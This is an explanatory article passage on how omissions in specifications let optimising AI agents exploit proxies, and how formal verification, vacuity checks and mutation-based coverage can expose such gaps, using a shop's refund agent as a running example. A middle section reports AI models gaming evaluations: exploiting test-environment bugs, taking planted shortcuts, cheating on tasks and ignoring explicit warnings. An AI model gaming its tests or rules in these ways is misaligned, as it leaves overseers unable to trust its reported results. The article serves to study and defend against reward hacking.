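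The minimum values in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are invariants, so the example can also show what happens when the designers add one. If they require diversity to stay at 4 or above, the system ends at (6.48, 6.48, 4, 0) with utility 16.96. Diversity is exactly at the required minimum, and well-being, which no invariant protects, is still at 0. If they require at least 4 of both, the system ends at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4) with utility 19.66, close to the best possible 20. Invariants can therefore help a great deal even when the objective stays wrong, but each one protects only the attribute it covers, and only up to the level it sets.

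Dalrymple and colleagues also distinguish a safety specification from a *reward function*, the score that many AI systems learn to maximise. They allow a safety specification to include a score only if the score has an upper limit, because they want a system to be able to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For instance, if the specification requires the day's refunds to total less than $10,000, the agent gains nothing by reducing them further once they are below that limit. If it were told to keep refunds as low as possible, it would have a reason to turn away every customer.

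An upper limit on the score doesn't prevent harm by itself. The proxy in the four-attribute example can never exceed 14.14, but the harm happens as it rises towards that limit. A requirement that revenue and engagement total at least 10 would be safer, because (5, 5, 5, 5) already satisfies it and the system would have no reason to optimise further. But it would still permit (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). A specification that a system can fully satisfy also doesn't remove the pressure from the system's other goals. The refund agent can satisfy both invariants and still search the permitted refunds for those that earn the best ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at optimising or planning.

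### Which proxies can a system exploit?

Some omissions are harmless even under optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact criterion. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *J(π)* is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true objective:

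*J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)*

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers, so the robot can safely optimise it. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. Intuitively, omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

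The proxy that omits the kitchen was safe, but it becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, it earns 0.5 on average by both the proxy and the owner's true values. If it cleans only the kitchen every day, it earns 0 by the proxy but 1 by the true values. The first policy therefore scores higher than the second by the proxy, but lower by the true values.

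Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once the robot has enough freedom. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy that mixes its actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true objective does. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the weights of two such sums differ by more than scale, the sums rise in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because these include such variations too.

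According to an earlier proof, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that proof and shows that world models have a similar problem. When the set of policies is large, a wrong world model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee a safe alternative. A system that searches for plans in an imperfect world model can therefore choose plans that work only in the model.

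Hackability is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts reversals that are harmless or that no optimiser is likely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but nobody needs to worry that it will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy achieves. If the starting state is the reference, the content system fails this test without extra invariants, because utility falls from 16 to 14.14. With diversity held at 4 or above, it passes, because utility rises to 16.96, although a much better state was available.

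### If attributes don't compete, or optimisation stops early

The argument behind both theorems requires attributes to compete for resources. Suppose revenue and engagement shared a budget of 100, while diversity and well-being had a separate one. The system could raise the first two to 7.07 each and leave the other two at 7, and utility would rise from 16 to 28.14. Competition can also be too weak to lower utility. If the limit applied to the plain sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, each unit gained in one attribute would take one unit from another, and utility would stay at 16 however far the system optimised.

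So it matters which missing rules conflict with the goal. The refund agent's one-refund rule conflicts directly with ratings, because customers are happier with two refunds for an order than with one. The rule about cards conflicts with ratings only when a customer asks for a different card. The secrecy rule seldom conflicts with them, but an agent that has to refuse Ana a refund might soothe her by explaining that a large refund to Ben has used up the day's limit.

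Stopping early can help too. In the four-attribute example, the system does net good at every point until its proxy score reaches 14, which is 99% of the maximum. A weak optimiser might never get that far. But the proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. Finding the right moment would require measuring the attributes that the designers left out. The true reward can also fall suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which it rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite an earlier set of experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose having people revise the proxy as the system runs, or limiting the system's effects on everything the proxy omits.

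### Evidence from current AI models

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test setup. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The estimate for this model depended mostly on what counts as doing the task, which the automatic score had failed to capture.

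Software tests offer a closer parallel to a specification with gaps. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, while a hidden set checked the features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between scores on the two sets grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. Some of this gap may be due to honest mistakes rather than exploitation, but in either case, passing the visible tests became a weaker sign that the program worked as the code grew.

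In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told seven agents to get the best score on prediction tasks containing an optional shortcut, which raised the visible score but was useless on new data. Agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, according to the average of two AI judges' assessments. The rate fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% for the smallest to 47.9% for the largest, probably because honest solutions became easier to find. That fits the theory that an omission does the most harm where a high score can't be reached honestly.

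Models vary enormously in how often they break unstated rules. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents tasks such as job assessments and competitions, where common sense makes it clear that agents should do their own work but the instructions mostly don't list what is off limits. Cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The company Gray Swan later found a similarly wide range in 25 scenarios of its own, with rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The low rates are encouraging, but Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their test shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

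It isn't clear that more capable models exploit gaps more often. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they came across an opportunity. But according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear link to capability. The institute attributes much of the difference to how developers train their models. This is consistent with the mathematics, which describes a robot that maximises its proxy, because training can produce a model that doesn't.

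Adding the missing rule to the instructions did not stop the shortcuts. When Prasad and colleagues included a warning against them, the average rate fell by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%, and one model took shortcuts more often. In Phan and colleagues' tests, explicit reminders could reduce cheating substantially but did not end it. The agents could ignore these rules because they were only requests. If the shop instead adds the rule about cards to the code that checks the refund agent's proposals, training the model on ratings can no longer lead it to send a refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase.

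## Can a verifier reveal that a property is missing?

The shop can add the rule about cards only after somebody notices that it is missing. The verifier examines every step the agent can take, but it cannot detect a requirement that nobody has written. It can expose unstated assumptions, contradictory requirements and properties that hold for the wrong reason.

### The logical limit

Let *S* be the specification and *P* a property that *S* doesn't imply. Then at least one run satisfies *S* and violates *P*. A system that produces only that run meets *S*, so a verifier will correctly accept it.

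A better verifier couldn't warn that an invariant is missing. Suppose an electronics shop and a gift shop both use the refund agent, with the same code, world model and two invariants. The electronics shop needs refunds to go back to the card that paid, while the gift shop is happy to send them to any card the customer names. The rule about cards is therefore a missing invariant only for the electronics shop. But what each shop wants is not part of the verifier's input, so the verifier receives the same input from both and must give both the same output. If it warned that a rule about cards was missing, the warning would be wrong for the gift shop.

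A tool could instead list the properties that the specification does not imply. The list would be endless, and almost all of its entries, such as "no refund is ever exactly $13", would be useless. The rule about cards would also be on the list, but nothing would mark it as important.

A proof can show when you're done checking a stated property, but not when the list of properties is complete. This limits the advantage that Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up &Truth sells formal verification, described in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*. He said software testers can never be sure they have found every problem, and argued that the advantage of verification is knowing when you're done.

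Model checkers also give engineers little information after a successful check. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that most tools stop when a check succeeds, whereas a failed check produces a run that violates the property. They add that the designer often writes the specification, so any behaviour missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

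### Counterexamples and unstated assumptions

A failed check can expose an assumption that nobody wrote down. The proof of the refund agent's daily limit treats each refund as a single step, in which the code reads the day's total, checks the limit and pays. Suppose the shop gets busier and runs two copies of the code, and an engineer changes the model so that reading the total and paying are separate steps. The verifier now reports this run:

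1. The day's refunds total $9,960.
2. Copy A reads the total and finds room for a $40 refund.
3. Copy B reads the same total and finds room for another $40 refund.
4. Both copies pay, and the total reaches $10,040.

The original proof assumed that one refund always finishes before the next begins. If refunds overlap, they can cause a fault called a *race condition*. The engineer could make the copies of the program take turns, or could write the assumption into the model and ensure that the shop runs only one copy.

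The verifier found this problem because people had already stated the daily limit and split the refund into separate steps. If the model had still treated a refund as one step, the verifier would have accepted the code and the shop could have overspent.

### Auxiliary invariants

To save time, the code keeps a running total, *t*, instead of adding up all the day's refunds whenever it considers a new one. It pays an amount *x* only if *t + x ≤ 10,000*, and then adds *x* to *t*. The daily limit, however, is a condition on the refunds themselves: *Σ a(r) ≤ 10,000*, summed over *D*, the set of refunds paid today.

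Verifiers often prove invariants by induction. A condition *I* is *inductive* if it passes two tests:

- *I* holds in the initial state.
- Whenever *I* holds in a state and the system takes a permitted step, *I* also holds in the next state.

Every inductive condition is an invariant, but an invariant can fail to be inductive because the test on steps covers every state in which *I* holds, including states that the system can never reach.

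The daily limit fails the test. Take a state in which the day's refunds total $10,000 but *t* is 0. The limit holds there. The code checks that 0 + 40 is at most 10,000 and pays another $40, so the refunds now total $10,040. The real agent can't get into such a state, but the daily limit alone doesn't rule it out. The verifier reports the failed step, which engineers call a *counterexample to induction*, and the proof can't continue until somebody supplies a condition that excludes it:

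*t = Σ a(r)*, summed over *D*

This is an *auxiliary invariant*, a condition that engineers add only so that a stated property can be proved. Both sides are 0 at the start. A payment of *x* adds *x* to both, midnight resets both to 0, and a new order changes neither. The daily limit now passes as well, because after a payment the refunds total *Σ a(r) + x*, which equals *t + x*, and the code has checked that *t + x* is at most 10,000.

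The verifier revealed that the proof lacked an auxiliary invariant, which is easy to confuse with a missing requirement. If a programmer rewrites the code to add up the refunds afresh each time, the variable *t* and its invariant both disappear, and nobody is worse off. Deleting the check for earlier refunds on the same order, however, can lose the shop money.

The proof of the daily limit doesn't use the one-refund rule. Ten refunds of $40 on one order add $400 to *t* and $400 to the sum, so the two stay equal and the limit still holds. The verifier stops once the induction succeeds.

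With different code, a programmer might discover the rule by luck. Suppose the code kept a table with one row per order and calculated *t* by adding up the rows. A second refund on the same order would overwrite the first, *t* would be too low, and the proof would fail unless the agent never refunded an order twice in one day. But the programmer could also fix the proof by making the table add the two amounts together. The proof would then succeed even with repeated refunds, without anyone having to ask whether the shop wants them.

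Many tools search for auxiliary invariants automatically. Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino described in 2001, generates many candidate conditions from templates such as *x ≤ y*. It assumes them all, discards those the verifier can't establish, and repeats this with the rest until the verifier can establish every remaining candidate. IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, starts from the property the engineer wants to prove. When it finds a state from which the system could violate the property, it tries to show that the system can't reach that state. If it succeeds, it generalises the result into a condition that also excludes many similar states. It stops when these conditions are enough to prove the property by induction, or when it finds a real violation.

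A method like IC3 would stop after proving the daily limit, which it could do without the one-refund rule. Houdini could find the rule if one of its templates covered it, because the current code obeys it. But the rule would be listed among many other true statements about the code, such as "*t* is never negative", and somebody would have to recognise that the shop depends on it. Neither method could prove the rule about cards, because the code allows violations. (Recorded behaviour is a more promising source for that rule, since normal traffic obeys it.) So when a tool's developers claim that it finds missing invariants, they may mean only that it completes proofs of properties that people have already stated.

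### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose the shop adds a requirement that every refund request eventually gets an answer. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is:

*G (request → F answer)*

*G* means "in every state", and *F* means "in this state or a later one". The formula is also true if no request ever arrives, which is called vacuous satisfaction. If the engineer forgot to connect customers' messages to the variable *request*, that variable would be false in every state and the verifier would accept an agent that answered nobody.

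Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an automatic check for it in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the approach to a wider class of formulas in 1999. The verifier replaces part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the system still satisfies it, that part made no difference. The request formula has two such replacements:

- **Replace *answer* with *false*.** The formula becomes *G ¬request*, which means that no request ever arrives. If this holds, the agent's answers had nothing to do with the original success.
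- **Replace *request* with *true*.** The formula becomes *G F answer*, which means that the agent keeps giving answers for ever. If this holds, the agent would satisfy the original formula whether or not anybody asked for a refund.

If *G ¬request* fails, the verifier can show the engineer a run in which the agent answers a request, as an example of the property holding. Beer and colleagues reported in 2001 that typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously when they first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment.

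A vacuity check would also catch some faulty translations into Lean. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research by Cornish and colleagues, in which an AI translation tool was given the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The last number should be 45. The tool made *x* a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false step became provable. An engineer could detect the problem by replacing "3ˣ⁺² = 51" with *false* and finding that the statement was still provable.

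Vacuity can also show that the model lacks an event. Suppose the shop requires that the agent never refund an order after the customer's bank has reversed the payment, but the model has no step for that reversal. The requirement holds vacuously, and the warning leads the engineer to the missing step. But the check needs a formula to test, so it can't find a rule that nobody has written. Chockler and colleagues treat vacuity detection as a way to find mistakes in the model or in the stated properties, and say it is less clear how to check that a specification is complete.

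### Requirements that no system can meet

In *reactive synthesis*, a tool builds a controller from the specification instead of checking one that a programmer wrote. The controller must satisfy the specification whatever its environment does. A specification is *inconsistent* if no run satisfies all of it. It is *unrealisable* if no controller can guarantee it, even though some runs may satisfy it.

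Suppose the shop asks for an agent that pays every valid refund request on the day it arrives and never pays more than $10,000 in a day. These requirements are consistent, because an agent can meet both on a quiet day. But they are unrealisable, because no agent can meet both if 251 customers each make a valid request for $40 on the same day, for a total of $10,040. A synthesis tool can return this scenario as a *counterstrategy*, a way the environment can behave that makes every possible agent violate the specification.

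The tool can then search for an assumption that rules out the scenario. In *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011), Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia generate candidate assumptions from templates, look for ones that exclude the counterstrategy, and repeat until a controller exists. For the shop, a suitable assumption is that valid requests never total more than $10,000 in a day. Assuming that nobody ever asks for a refund would also allow a controller, but it would make the requirement to pay requests vacuous. In 2008, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann studied how to find assumptions that restrict the surroundings as little as possible.

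Even the mildest assumption may be false, and the tool can't detect this. In the week after Christmas, the shop might well receive $30,000 of valid requests. It would then have to raise the limit or make some customers wait, which is a business decision.

A missing requirement can't make a specification unrealisable. Any controller that meets a list of requirements also meets the list with one of them removed, so leaving out the rule about cards can only make the specification easier to meet. The check becomes useful once the shop adds the rule. The rule conflicts with same-day payment whenever a customer's card has been closed, so the tool would report a problem and the shop would learn that its new rule needs an exception.

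### Bugs found by the act of formalising

Engineers can find gaps before they prove anything, because to write a formal description they have to settle questions that ordinary language leaves open. To describe the refund agent, for instance, an engineer has to decide what kind of number an amount is. If amounts can be negative, a "refund" of −$5,000 satisfies both invariants and allows $15,000 of real refunds on the same day. An engineer who notices this will require amounts to be positive, but one who chooses natural numbers out of habit won't notice the problem, although the real code may accept negative amounts.

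This kind of exercise takes much less work with AI models. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted on X about using Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the model wrote the formal versions in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language often used to model systems whose parts run at the same time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs and race conditions.

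The figure of 16 comes from a post by Cherny, who has a commercial interest in it because he heads the product that such results promote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Tolmach and Klaus have an interest too, because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells audits and formal proofs (*Assurance work by formal methods experts*) and benefits if customers believe they still need experts.

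Tolmach and Klaus nevertheless accept that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find them, but they object that it doesn't show the code is correct. When Claude reads a program and describes it in Lean, it produces an interpretation that may leave out an error path without causing any proof to fail. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the storage system Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models in that test, specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

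The objection matters less for finding bugs than for proving correctness. A partly wrong model can still be useful for finding bugs, because a bug report needs only one suspicious run that a programmer can reproduce in the real code. Proving correctness requires a faithful model and a complete list of requirements. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, the page for a free tool based on the method Cherny promoted, makes this distinction. The tool tries to reproduce each counterexample in the source code, and the page describes a successful check as establishing the stated properties under the stated assumptions and bounds.

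Other companies have had similar results. Category Labs, also describing its own work, reports in *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to construct proofs about the same code.

In a much larger project, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that sells formal verification, had Claude convert existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, along with bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report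 in Russian.

The proofs show that 239 entry points don't crash under certain conditions. Almost every program needs this property, so Claude didn't have to work out what each library was for. A similar proof about the refund agent would show that it never crashes, but not that it sends money to the right card.

Another Anthropic experiment measured how much it helps to know the right invariant. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules that govern it. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code for 21 known bugs of this kind, in software such as the database SQLite. They counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the unpatched and patched versions behaved differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed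 flaws* (2026) gives the results for the two most successful methods:

| Method | Model had to infer the invariant | Researchers supplied the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

When the model had the invariant, it found nearly every bug, whether it attempted a proof or reviewed the code. Without the invariant, it found fewer bugs by attempting a proof than by reviewing the code. This doesn't match Category Labs' experience, but these proofs were informal and Category Labs asked for formal ones.

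The 11 bugs found in code review are consistent with the logical limit. A language model has learned from a lot of other software, so it can guess what a program is for, whereas a verifier works only from the formal description it receives. The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. When asked about them without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024. But the later Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without the invariants, including five of the nine that no model had recalled, so memory can't explain all of its finds. Anthropic's researchers still regard "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a challenge.

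## How can one measure whether enough properties have been written?

A verifier can show which parts of the system the specification constrains, although it can't list the requirements that people forgot. The method is to change the system slightly and verify it again. If the proof fails, the specification constrains the part that changed. If the proof still succeeds, the specification permits both versions, and an engineer can ask whether it should. The share of changes that make the proof fail is one measure of *specification coverage*.

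The refund agent's code makes three checks before it pays. Deleting one check at a time gives three *mutants*, copies of the system with one small deliberate change each:

| Deleted check | What the mutant can do | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is at most the order's price | Pay $400 on a $40 order | Fails on the first invariant |
| The day's refunds stay within $10,000 | Pay 251 refunds of $40 in a day | Fails on the second invariant |
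| The order has had no earlier refund | Refund a $40 order ten times | Succeeds |

A mutant *survives* if the proof still succeeds; otherwise, the specification has *killed* it. Here the specification kills two of the three mutants, so the score is 67%. The surviving mutant shows that the code contains a check that no stated property requires, which leads directly to the missing one-refund rule. Once the shop adds that rule, the specification kills the third mutant too.

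None of the three mutants leads to the rule about cards. The code doesn't check the card, so there is no check to delete. With the one-refund rule in place, the specification scores 100%, but the agent can still send $40 to a stranger's card.

### Early coverage measures

The idea of measuring this comes from hardware verification. In "Have I written enough properties?" (1999), Katz, Geist and Grumberg compared a system with the most permissive system its specification allows. According to Chockler and colleagues, this comparison can reveal parts of the system that are irrelevant to the specification, different behaviours that the specification treats as the same, and behaviours that the specification allows but the system never produces.

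The most permissive refund agent that the specification allows would pay any amount up to an order's price, to any card, any number of times, until the day's refunds reached $10,000. It could refund one order ten times. The real agent never does this, so comparing the two reveals that the specification lacks a rule limiting each order to one refund. But the real agent also pays any card that the language model proposes, so the comparison doesn't reveal the missing rule about cards.

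A system passes this test only if its behaviour matches the permissive system's step for step. Chockler and colleagues consider that too strict, because a specification should be much more abstract than the system that implements it. For instance, the shop may not care which of two simultaneous requests the agent handles first, but its specification would have to fix the order for the system to pass.

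Hoskote and colleagues, also in 1999, changed the system instead. They modelled it as a graph of states, each labelled with the signals that are true in it. If the system satisfies a formula *φ*, a state *s* is *q-covered* by *φ* when flipping the value of the signal *q* in *s* alone makes *φ* fail.

To apply this to the refund agent, let *pay* be true in the states where the code pays a proposal. Let *a* be the proposed amount, *p* the order's price and *t* the day's total so far. The two invariants then say what must be true whenever the code pays, with *G* again meaning "in every state":

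*G (pay → a ≤ p)* and *G (pay → t + a ≤ 10,000)*

Consider three states:

- **The proposal is for $400 on a $40 order.** The code refuses, so *pay* is false. Flipping it to true violates the first formula, so the state is covered.
- **The proposal is for a second $40 refund on an order, and the daily limit has room.** The code refuses. Flipping *pay* to true violates neither formula, so the state is uncovered. This is the one-refund gap.
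- **The proposal is valid.** The code pays. Flipping *pay* to false violates neither formula, so this state is uncovered too.

The third state reveals a gap that the deletion mutants could not, because deleting a check only makes the agent pay more. Nothing in the specification requires the agent to pay anybody, so a shop that wanted customers to receive their refunds would have to add that requirement.

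The obvious way to compute this coverage is to run the model checker once for every state. Hoskote and colleagues' algorithm was much faster, but it accepted only a restricted class of formulas and computed a slightly different set of states. Chockler and colleagues found some of its results counter-intuitive. For example, the formula *q → q* is true of every system and so should cover nothing, but the algorithm counted every state in which *q* was true as covered.

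In 2001, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi proposed two distinctions that any coverage measure should respect, one of which is between *state-based* and *logic-based* changes. A state-based change flips a signal *q* in a single state *s*. Because a signal in a circuit can also affect what happens next, their definition redirects every transition into *s* to its *twin*, the state that differs from *s* only in *q*. A logic-based change fixes the signal at 0 or at 1 in every state. A signal is *0-covered* if fixing it at 0 makes the specification fail, and *1-covered* if fixing it at 1 does.

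The refund agent's signal *refunded* records whether an order has already had a refund. Fixing it at 0 has the same effect as deleting the check, since the code then treats every order as not yet refunded. Both invariants still hold, so the signal is not 0-covered. Fixing it at 1 makes the agent refuse every proposal, and both invariants still hold, so the signal is not 1-covered either. The agent uses this signal in every decision, but the specification doesn't constrain it.

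They also distinguish the system from its environment. An engineer learns nothing from flipping an input, because the environment can already supply every value. The refund agent's proposals are inputs from a language model that may propose anything, so only the code's own signals are worth changing.

In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues address the further complication that a run can visit the same state many times. An engineer can flip the signal on every visit (*structure coverage*), on one visit (*node coverage*) or on any selection of visits (*tree coverage*). The choice can affect whether the change violates a requirement. Suppose a system has a single state, which it visits forever, and always replies in English. If at least one reply must be in English, flipping every visit violates the requirement, but flipping one doesn't. If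 the replies must be either all in English or all in another language, flipping one visit violates the requirement, but flipping every visit doesn't. Tree coverage includes both cases, because the selection can be one visit or all of them.

Low coverage doesn't always mean that a property is missing. Chockler and colleagues point out that the system may instead contain something redundant. When the third mutant survives, the shop's specification may need a rule, or its code may have a pointless check. The measurement is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the shop needs can tell which explanation is right.

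### Properties generated from the proof or the code

Verifying every mutant separately is slow. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (Ghassabani et al., 2017) instead examines the proof of the original system. An *inductive validity core* is a minimal set of parts of the model that suffices for a proof. Parts outside the core are not needed for that proof, so they count as uncovered. One of the resulting measures is rigorous and, according to the paper, takes substantially less computation than mutation.

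The proof of the refund agent's first invariant needs only the price check, and the proof of the second needs the check on the daily total. Neither proof needs the check for earlier refunds, so that check is in neither core. This shows the engineer that an invariant is missing, without the need to build a mutant.

Coverage measures identify a neglected part of the system but leave the engineer to work out the missing property. Goldberg (2020), in *Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties*, describes a way to generate the property itself. His method applies to circuits, which engineers can describe as a list of clauses that must all be true. A small part of the refund agent's code is simple enough to treat the same way, using four true-or-false variables:

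- *u*: the order has had an earlier refund (input)
- *v*: the proposal passes the other two checks (input)
- *y*: the order counts as new (internal)
- *z*: the code pays (output)

The code sets *y* to "not *u*" and *z* to "*y* and *v*". As clauses, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", this is:

*(¬y ∨ ¬u), (y ∨ u), (¬z ∨ y), (¬z ∨ v), (z ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬v)*

Now take the first clause, *¬y ∨ ¬u*, which says that an order with an earlier refund doesn't count as new. What does it contribute to the relation between inputs and output, once we hide the internal variable *y*? *Partial quantifier elimination* answers this by finding a formula *Q* that doesn't mention *y* and satisfies:

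*∃y [all five clauses] ≡ Q ∧ ∃y [the other four clauses]*

Here *∃y* means "for some value of *y*". The other four clauses alone would allow *u*, *v* and *z* all to be true, with *y* true as well, which is a payment on an order that has already had a refund. All five clauses together forbid this. The difference is the formula *Q = ¬z ∨ ¬u*, which means that the code never pays for an order that has had an earlier refund.

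This is the one-refund rule written as a formula. The tool then checks whether the specification implies *Q*. The refund agent's two invariants don't imply it, so the specification is incomplete, and an engineer has to decide whether the shop wants *Q*. If so, the shop adds *Q* to the specification, and if not, the code has a bug because it rules out behaviour that people want.

Repeating this for every clause produces what Goldberg calls a *structurally complete* specification, by analogy with tests that exercise every piece of a design. The work per property ranges from roughly proportional to the size of the circuit, for a property about a single test input, to exponential. A fully complete specification, in Goldberg's sense, would determine the circuit's output for every input. It could still allow unacceptable behaviour, because it could be an exact description of a faulty circuit.

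### Mutation tests of verified software

Mutation of software raises a practical problem. A program has many more places to change than most people could check by hand, and many survivors are harmless. In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) presents a tool called FAST that uses the program's ordinary tests to sort them. The specification, the code and the tests should all follow from the same requirements, but different people often write them, in different languages. They are therefore less likely to contain the same mistake. FAST runs each mutant through both the verifier and the tests:

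| Proof | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fail | The specification lacks something that the tests check |
| Succeeds | Pass, and exercise the changed code | The specification leaves this open on purpose |
| Succeeds | Pass, but don't exercise the changed code | A person has to decide |
| Fails | Pass | The tests may be incomplete |
| Fails | Fail | No sign of a gap |

If the refund agent's developers had a test that requests a second refund and expects a refusal, the third mutant would pass the proof and fail the test. FAST would then report the missing rule without anyone having to inspect the mutant.

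Ji applied the tool to two verified programs. The first was the Diem Payment Network, a payment system written in Move, a language that Meta developed for blockchain programs. The program was small enough for the tool to try a mutation at each of 404 places, along with some combinations of up to three mutations. Sixteen mutants still passed the proof. Thirteen revealed omissions in the specification, which the project fixed, and three were harmless.

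One of the thirteen resembles the refund agent's problem. After each transaction, the code adds 1 to a sequence number in the sender's account, so that nobody can submit the same transaction again. When FAST changed the 1 to 0, the proof still succeeded, but a unit test failed because it compared the number before and after. One extra condition fixed the gap by requiring the new sequence number to equal the old one plus 1.

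The second program was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It had 6,772 places to mutate, too many to try every possibility, so FAST used an evolutionary search. It kept the mutants that caused fewer or new verification errors and mutated those further. In one case, disabling an input check took two changes to the same function. The proof failed with either change alone but succeeded with both.

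In 72 hours, the search produced 348 survivors. Ji examined 22 of them, giving priority to mutants that had failed a test, and confirmed 21 as blind spots in the specification. Because of how she chose them, this rate of about 95% can't be generalized to all survivors. Still, a simple automatic search could find many gaps in a specification that experts in formal methods had written for widely used security software.

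MutDafny, a tool that Amaral and colleagues built for the verification language Dafny, makes 40 kinds of change to programs. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages, and ten come from the researchers' study of 1,475 likely bug fixes in Dafny projects. They ran the tool on 794 programs and generated 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, excluding invalid mutants and those the verifier couldn't settle in time.

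Even a single survivor can reveal a serious weakness. Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 survivors from 24 files and found that 77 of them pointed to weak specifications in five programs. One program inserts a value into a search tree, and its specification requires the result to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that returned the old tree unchanged would pass. The researchers call these specifications real-world, although language models had generated four of the five programs for an earlier study.

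A tool can also change the specification and leave the code alone. One of the three techniques in IronSpec (2024) strengthens the specification and checks whether the code still satisfies it. If it does, the original specification required less than the code does, and an engineer can consider adopting the stronger version. According to Amaral and colleagues, this technique found two faults in the specifications of 14 Dafny methods. For the refund agent, a tool could strengthen the limit on each refund into a limit on all refunds for the same order. The code would satisfy the new limit, which would reveal the gap. If the tool instead added the rule about cards, the code would fail, and the failure would look the same as for any other rule the code doesn't follow.

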